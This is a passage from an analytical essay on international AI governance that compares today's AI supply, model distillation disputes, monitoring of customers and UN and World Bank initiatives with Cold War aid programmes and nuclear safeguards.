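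Being able to close an account helps only if the supplier knows how the customer is using it. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. It relied on The Guardian's evidence because its privacy commitments kept it from reading what the unit had stored. The unit could still look for another cloud company.

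The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that employees of the Chinese supplier Huawei had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it. Like the American police advisers, Huawei's staff were working for governments that welcomed them, so there was no official complaint to investigate. AI reduces the staff needed for surveillance, because software can now read and sort messages that would once have required a large office of clerks. Cameras that a city bought to manage traffic can also help the police identify who attended a rally.

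To catch such uses, a provider has to look at what its customers do. A provider that can tell when a ministry is using its model to track journalists can also learn about the ministry's budget or negotiating position, and its own government may ask for that information. This is why monitoring that reassures Washington worries officials in Nairobi. An open-weight model keeps the ministry's secrets from the supplier, but it would also hide a police force's use of the model against journalists.

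In this respect a hosted model resembles the American-fuelled reactors that Sweden chose. It is often the cheaper and better product, but it needs constant supply from abroad, and every new customer gives the supplier's government another means of pressure. An open-weight model is more like a reactor that runs on a country's own uranium, as India's later ones did. In the earlier example of 100 countries, the customers most likely to misuse a model are also the most likely to leave a hosted service for open weights. American companies then mostly monitor customers who have done nothing wrong, unless the monitoring is cheap and discreet enough that customers don't mind it.

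As a compromise, the buyer's own data protection authority could run the monitoring on computers inside the country and report only certain serious abuses to the supplier. Courts or a legislature would need access too, because the arrangement would fail if the government were the abuser. Developers of open models can test them for dangerous abilities before release, when they can still decide not to publish. After release, they depend on recipients' honesty, as Canada did.

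### The charge that Chinese companies copy American models

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of a kind of diversion, in which a customer uses a service to build its competitor. The technique is called distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The complaint is that Chinese developers distill other companies' models, against the terms of service.

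OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The American government has since repeated the accusation. Chinese officials reject it as groundless, and DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it had collected contained many of them.

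Outsiders cannot settle these accusations because the accusers, who are also competitors, hold the records. Anthropic's figures are specific enough to be credible, and a company that opens thousands of false accounts presumably has something to hide. But the figures do not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying. Sixteen million exchanges are a small fraction of the text used to train a large model, though training on a strong model's answers can improve a model much more per page than training on ordinary web text. Writers and publishers who have sued American developers for training on books and articles without permission also find the developers' complaints about unauthorised use a little hollow.

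The dispute matters to other countries because the copied abilities, if there are any, end up in open-weight models that anyone can download. A company in Jakarta may be using some of Claude's skill without knowing it, and without the safeguards Anthropic put around it. The company may also be hurt by American providers' response to the dispute, because their identity checks and regional restrictions affect honest foreign developers too. Saudi Arabia's humain-m3 is built on a MiniMax model, so serious American action against MiniMax could leave Humain defending a product whose origins it could not investigate.

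### Does AI have an equivalent of weapons-grade material?

The nuclear safeguards system could work because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries could make and inspectors could measure by weight. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, since very few companies can make them. But smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Trained models are software, which anyone can copy.

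The essay adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how its neighbours treat it. AI gives more advantage the better it is, as engines and electricity did, so there is no single threshold for inspectors to monitor. AI is also a general-purpose technology that can help with almost any office job, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A rule strict enough to prevent all military use of AI would stop most of its civilian uses too.

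These are good reasons not to copy the nuclear rules, but the contrast is less sharp than the essay suggests. The quarrel over CIRUS was about the meaning of "peaceful", and counting kilograms would not have resolved it. A year after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department did find something it could restrict. Its June 2026 order cut off foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models within days. As long as a company keeps a model's weights secret, they are scarce, expensive to make and possible to guard, much like enriched uranium. The comparison fails if the weights leak, because a thief can copy them endlessly and the owner cannot count what is missing.

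The works that Hatz reviews make many of the same points. Several recommend controlling chips because software is so hard to inspect, though one concedes that chips give off no radiation to detect and that nuclear history has no equivalent to publishing a model's weights. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because people can learn from history without copying it. It offers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, examples of what failed, and proof that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. That is a fair defence, but almost any well-documented history could offer warnings. The nuclear record is more useful for understanding distrust, because that argument does not depend on whether chips resemble uranium. Hatz reports the criticism that plans to let a "club" of advanced countries control the inputs could divide the world as the nuclear rules did.

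Hatz and a co-author, who also wrote the essays on Atoms for Peace, propose basing restrictions on a model's abilities instead of on materials. Under what they call "if-then commitments", developers could continue their work until tests showed that a model had passed an agreed threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone planning a mass attack. They would then have to add protections or stop. This suits AI better than counting chips, and it would treat an American and a Chinese model alike if both took the same tests. It would not help with surveillance, because a government can use a model's ordinary abilities against its own people.

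Somebody also has to choose the thresholds for these tests and run them. Most people who know how to do this now work for the leading developers or for institutes in a few rich countries. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that had no part in writing the tests could object to them on the grounds Bhabha gave in 1956.

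## Aid through the United Nations and other shared bodies

To avoid depending on rules that others wrote, poorer countries pressed from the late 1940s for aid to come through organisations in which they had a vote. They thought this would prevent any single donor from attaching conditions to the aid or withdrawing all of it in a quarrel. They partly succeeded. How far this eased their distrust depended on who paid and who controlled the work on the ground, which was not always clear when a project carried the UN's name.

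### The Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance

Truman's Point Four speech prompted the UN to enlarge its small programme of advisers and fellowships. Governments approved the Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance in 1949, and it began work in July 1950. Its staff could help a country only if the government asked, and they were not allowed to attach political conditions. The recipient government paid part of the cost, usually for local staff and offices.

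The early requests were modest and, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, included economic advisers, statisticians and social welfare experts. A board of officials from the UN and its agencies ran the programme, and a committee of governments reviewed their reports. At first each agency received a fixed share of the money, 29 per cent for FAO and 22 per cent for the WHO. This gave agency staff a reason to seek requests in their own field, so a health ministry might ask for whatever its last WHO visitor had suggested. In the mid-1950s the UN dropped the fixed shares and let each government draw up a single programme within a planned total.

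The experts came from dozens of countries. Britain, the United States and France supplied many of them, but an Indian engineer could advise abroad while a Dane taught in India. In their own programmes, neither superpower treated poor countries as sources of expertise.

Governments chose each year how much to contribute. Delegates to the UN General Assembly recorded that voting for a funding target did not oblige anyone to help meet it. In 1953 ten countries asked the Assembly to note "with regret" that some governments had not paid what they had pledged. The United States paid about 60 per cent of the total at first and roughly half by the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union gave nothing until 1953, and then paid in roubles, which the UN could spend only on Soviet goods and specialists.

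The programme was also small. In *U.S. position on SUNFED and possible alternatives*, the American official Kotschnig put it at $30 million a year in June 1956, about a fifth of what Point Four had received three years earlier.

Sharing the cost gave recipients some protection against a cut-off, but less than one might expect from the number of contributors. Suppose every donor has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, independently of the others. A programme with one donor would lose all its money about once in ten years. A programme with ten equal donors would lose half its money or more about once in 600 years. But if one of the ten paid half the budget, the programme would lose at least half its money about once in ten years. Seventy-eight governments pledged money for 1959, but the programme still depended heavily on Congress.

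Nobody measured whether the UN's name made recipients more trusting. Burma kept using UN specialists after it ended the American programme in 1953, which suggests that it might have. But this is weak evidence, because accepting a few statisticians commits a government to very little.

### The failed campaign for a UN capital fund

Recipients also wanted the UN to pay for roads, power stations and schools. In the early 1950s they began campaigning for a Special United Nations Fund for Economic Development, or SUNFED, which would make grants and cheap loans. A committee of nine experts suggested that it needed at least $250 million to start, less than a fifth of the cost of the Aswan High Dam. One delegate told a UN General Assembly committee that poor countries wanted foreign aid "but not at the price of their independence".

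American officials argued that the fund would be too small to matter. The U.S. State Department's *United States Position Paper on the Special United Nations Fund*, drafted in 1955, said the fund would spend much of its money on overheads and spread the rest thinly over many continents. It said Washington would reconsider once disarmament had freed some money. These worries were reasonable for a fund of that size, but the size depended largely on the United States. The same paper advised American delegates to have the plan sent to governments for further study, because "it is in our interest to delay such action".

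The donors worried at least as much about control. Under most versions of the plan, each country would have had one vote, whereas at the World Bank, countries that pay in more have more votes. The few rich countries resisted because they were afraid of being outvoted, according to *SUNFED versus World Bank*, an article in the left-wing magazine International Viewpoint that draws on the Bank's historians.

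Kotschnig's memorandum supports this account. He proposed expanding technical assistance instead of creating SUNFED. He also proposed cutting the committee of governments that supervised technical assistance from 18 members to 12, with six seats for the main contributors. This would give the United States "a predominant position in the allocation of funds" without "weighted voting and other highly unpopular devices". A country that pays half the cost has a fair claim to a large say, but Kotschnig wanted the United States to have that influence without having to argue for it. A recipient who had read his memorandum would have been right to trust the committee less.

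The US government was divided over SUNFED. Kotschnig reported that the State Department's planners and its European and Near Eastern bureaus favoured setting up a fund early for political reasons, and he feared that Moscow would take the lead in supporting SUNFED. The economic bureau and the Treasury were against it. *Counter-Proposal to SUNFED* reports that the Treasury was "firmly opposed" even to the smaller substitute. The Soviet Union did back SUNFED, which cost it nothing while the fund did not exist, but it gave nearly all its own aid directly.

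The compromise was a Special Fund, which opened in 1959 and paid for surveys and training that might attract investors. In October 1958 SUNFED's eighteen sponsors told a committee of the UN General Assembly (1958) that they accepted it as a step towards a real capital fund. In its first five years the Special Fund sent out more than 1,500 experts, and its studies led to about $800 million of investment, according to *The seeds of development aid*, though some of that money might have come anyway.

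The cheap loans arrived in 1960 through the International Development Association, a new arm of the World Bank. India had supported SUNFED, but it came to accept the Bank's version and became the Association's largest borrower. The UN opened a capital fund in 1966, but rich countries gave it very little. Recipients had won much of the money they asked for, but donors still controlled it.

### Votes and inspections at the IAEA

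Developing countries gained more say at the IAEA, the agency that came out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. The United States wrote the first draft of the agency's statute with seven other countries, most of them uranium producers or close allies. After complaints, it widened the talks in 1956 to include the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. The twelve countries agreed to reserve seats on the governing board for the country most advanced in nuclear technology in each region. This gave India and South Africa seats from the start.

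Each member has one vote in the agency's general conference, and each board member has one on the board. This gave developing countries more influence as former colonies joined. The Soviet Union, India and others wanted a director from Asia or Africa in 1961, but the agency still chose a Swede, Sigvard Eklund. In 1973 the board grew from 25 members to 34, mostly to make room for developing countries. In 1977 it gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa was more advanced in nuclear technology.

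Votes did less to change inspections. In 1956 India objected to a clause that would have let the agency take custody of plutonium from members' reactors. Under a compromise, countries could keep what they needed for peaceful work as long as inspections continued. A government could also refuse a particular inspector, for example one it suspected of spying. But the nuclear powers still did not have to open their own plants to inspection, which was Bhabha's main complaint.

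Developing countries then raised a second complaint, about the budget. The agency paid for inspections out of members' compulsory dues but funded technical assistance mostly from voluntary gifts, so poor members could be less sure of receiving help than of being inspected. In the early 1970s the agency shielded poorer members from most of the rising cost of inspections, but it never made contributions to technical assistance compulsory.

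Even so, most developing countries joined and accepted inspectors. In the 1960s the United States began to hand the agency the inspections that American officials had carried out under US agreements. A government could more easily justify admitting an international official to its parliament than an American one. Having votes in the agency probably helped governments make that case, even though the rules remained unequal.

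### The WHO in India, 1974–75

The WHO's involvement did little to prevent distrust of the mosquito project near Delhi, where an American agency had a say over senior appointments. While parliament was investigating that project, the WHO was also helping India get rid of smallpox. Americans were prominent in that campaign too, many of them from the same agency, by then called the CDC. But more than 100,000 Indian health workers did the searching and vaccinating, and Indian officials shared in directing them. India had its last case in May 1975, about five weeks before the mosquito unit closed. The campaign met resistance, and vaccinators sometimes used force, but it caused no political scandal comparable to the one over the mosquito project.

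Nobody can say how much of the difference came from Indian control and how much from the results, since any family could see that smallpox was disappearing. Both superpowers also supported the smallpox campaign. The Soviet Union had proposed it in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine, and an American doctor ran it from the WHO's headquarters. Soviet involvement would have made it harder for an Indian politician to call the campaign an American plot.

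### What people in Uganda preferred

Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Michael Findley tested whether ordinary people care which kind of donor pays for aid. They described real development projects to about 3,600 Ugandans and randomly varied the funder they named. The funders included the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the United States, China and Uganda's own government. The researchers asked people for their opinions and also invited them to sign a petition or send a text message in support, which takes more effort than agreeing with an interviewer.

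People supported projects more when told the money was foreign than when told it was the government's. The gap was widest among those who thought the government corrupt. In a parallel experiment, members of parliament preferred government funding. Both results make sense if foreign donors limit what politicians can do with the money.

The differences between multilateral donors and single countries were slight. Even with all 3,600 people split into two equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a weak preference. But the findings count against the idea that a UN or World Bank label greatly changes public opinion of a project. Ugandan villagers had more reason to worry about their own government's officials than about the World Bank's voting rules.

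People may also not notice a donor's label. Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters found that few people in Bangladesh recognised the USAID brand, which appeared on the health clinics the agency funded. Telling people about the American funding slightly improved their general view of the United States but did not change their opinions on its foreign policy.

Officials seem to care more than the people who use a service about whether aid comes through a shared body. In 2014 AidData surveyed nearly 6,750 policymakers and practitioners in 126 low- and middle-income countries, who on average rated multilateral organisations as more influential and more helpful than individual donor governments. This was an opinion survey, not an experiment, and organisations like the World Bank may score well because they lend so much. Still, there is a stronger case for using shared bodies to reassure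 ministries than to reassure the people who use a service.

### The UN's AI panel and the Geneva meeting

In AI, the UN has started with advice and discussion. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years and review the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest. The panel may not recommend policies or cover military AI. The UN pays for it from existing budgets and voluntary gifts, and must publish the gifts, a rule that Indian members of parliament would have welcomed in 1969.

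The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and criticised the selection as opaque. The panel cannot make recommendations, let alone dictate policy, but Washington may fear that its reports will become the basis for rules later.

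The panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, after about three months' work. According to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the experts warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three academics on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, puts it at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

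After two days of talks, governments had agreed to no rules and promised no money. The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In it, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records, they observed four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
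- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide who can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A post by three academics on EJIL: Talk! found less agreement in the speeches. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while a joint statement from China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the post, universal access to AI was the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

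The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities. But in November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI with only 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process in advance. Many of the objecting governments had supported the panel nine months earlier, so they were probably objecting to the text and its sponsor more than to a role for the UN.

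Zambia abstained for the more practical reason that no money had been secured to help poorer countries take part properly in the second Dialogue. Governments that cannot afford to send anyone gain little from an equal vote.

### The planned World Bank fund

In February 2026, the White House announced the Treasury's AI fund at the World Bank as one of its measures to spread American AI. It did not give the fund's size, start date or voting rules, and in the same statement it rejected "bureaucracies and centralized control" over the technology.

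The fund's form matters because the Bank manages many trust funds for individual donors, who usually have a large say in how it spends their money. If the Treasury is the main donor, a recipient could in effect be dealing with the Treasury. The Bank's own decisions also reflect American views. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, more than any other member, and by custom it chooses the president. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes how Washington spent months pressing the Bank and its other shareholders to weaken or drop a plan for climate lending, and the Bank has since abandoned its target for such lending.

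The Bank has reasons to resist being used as a sales channel. It normally lets companies from any member country compete for contracts, and its *World Development Report 2026* offers advice on using AI without "deepening dependence on any single supplier". A simple test of whether the fund is shared in practice will be whether a ministry can use it to run an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, on its own servers. If ministries can buy only American packages, the fund will work like the tied loans of the 1960s.

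### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Researchers have proposed going further. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, describes three things that leading countries and companies could share. These are the means of building AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; and the proceeds, for example by paying part of companies' profits into a global development fund.

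The arrangements differ in who could take them away:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | The UN's existing budget and voluntary donors | The General Assembly, one country one vote | The Assembly, at a review due in its 2027–28 session; neither provides AI that anyone could switch off |
| World Bank fund | The US Treasury, perhaps with others | Not yet announced | The donors, for new money; for hosted models, also the provider or its government |
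| Shared chips, data and training | The countries and companies that lead in AI | Mostly the giver | The giver, for anything it has not yet delivered |
| Shared access to hosted models | The provider or a donor | The provider | The provider or its government |
| Shared open-weight models | The developer | The developer, until release | Nobody, once people have downloaded them |
| Shared profits | Companies, or taxpayers in rich countries | Whoever runs the fund | The payers, unless a law or treaty binds them |

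Dennis and colleagues recognize that motives conflict. Some supporters want to raise incomes in poor countries, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Governments of leading AI countries may want allies, customers or support for their preferred rules. One proposal is to give access to AI's benefits only to countries that follow agreed safety standards, much the same bargain that Atoms for Peace offered. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use such a scheme for coercion. They add that someone who cares about self-determination would see this as a fault, while a strategist in the leading country might see it as a benefit.

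Sharing could also spread dangerous abilities, and it might be unnecessary if markets bring AI to poor countries quickly anyway. Markets have spread chatbots almost everywhere but have done much less for speakers of small languages or clinics without reliable internet. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and useful public applications, while governments debate the rest.

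### The objection that shared bodies are slow and own no leading models

Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up the UN panel and Dialogue. They took eleven months to settle the rules and nearly another year to hold the first meeting. Between the panel's appointment and its first report, the US government cut off the world's access to Anthropic's newest models and then restored it. The UN had no power over either decision. It cannot offer a better model, and the companies and governments that own the best ones have little reason to let it decide who uses them.

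One reply is that rules need the consent of the countries they apply to. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, argues that rules written by rich countries and imposed on everyone else will lack the legitimacy they need to work, and will not fit local laws and institutions. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from New York University, also want the UN to lead, and have advised it on how to turn the discussions into action. Their case is strongest for rules, which fail if governments ignore them, but it offers little to a ministry that needs a working system this year.

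Okolo also describes how China has used the UN. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored its resolution on building AI capacity, and it has since organised a group of friendly states on the subject. The United States meanwhile let several AI programmes lapse. American officials worry that authoritarian governments will shape the UN's work on AI, but American absence makes that more likely. China has also founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN. Recipients may trust a body less if one superpower created it and the other refuses to join.

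Another reply is that a shared body can be useful without owning a model. The Expanded Programme hired people who had the know-how it lacked. A shared body could test models in local languages, train the people who negotiate contracts, and host open-weight models on machines shared by several countries. It would still depend on Washington for new chips.

Governments could also buy AI together. Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines through a joint fund since the late 1970s, and small countries get the same prices and terms as large ones. A dozen governments could buy hosted AI the same way, under one contract that guarantees notice before any suspension and time to switch suppliers. The contract could not override an export order, and the strongest models might remain unavailable. But a supplier that let down one member would risk losing the other eleven, and the group could start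 without a vote in the General Assembly.
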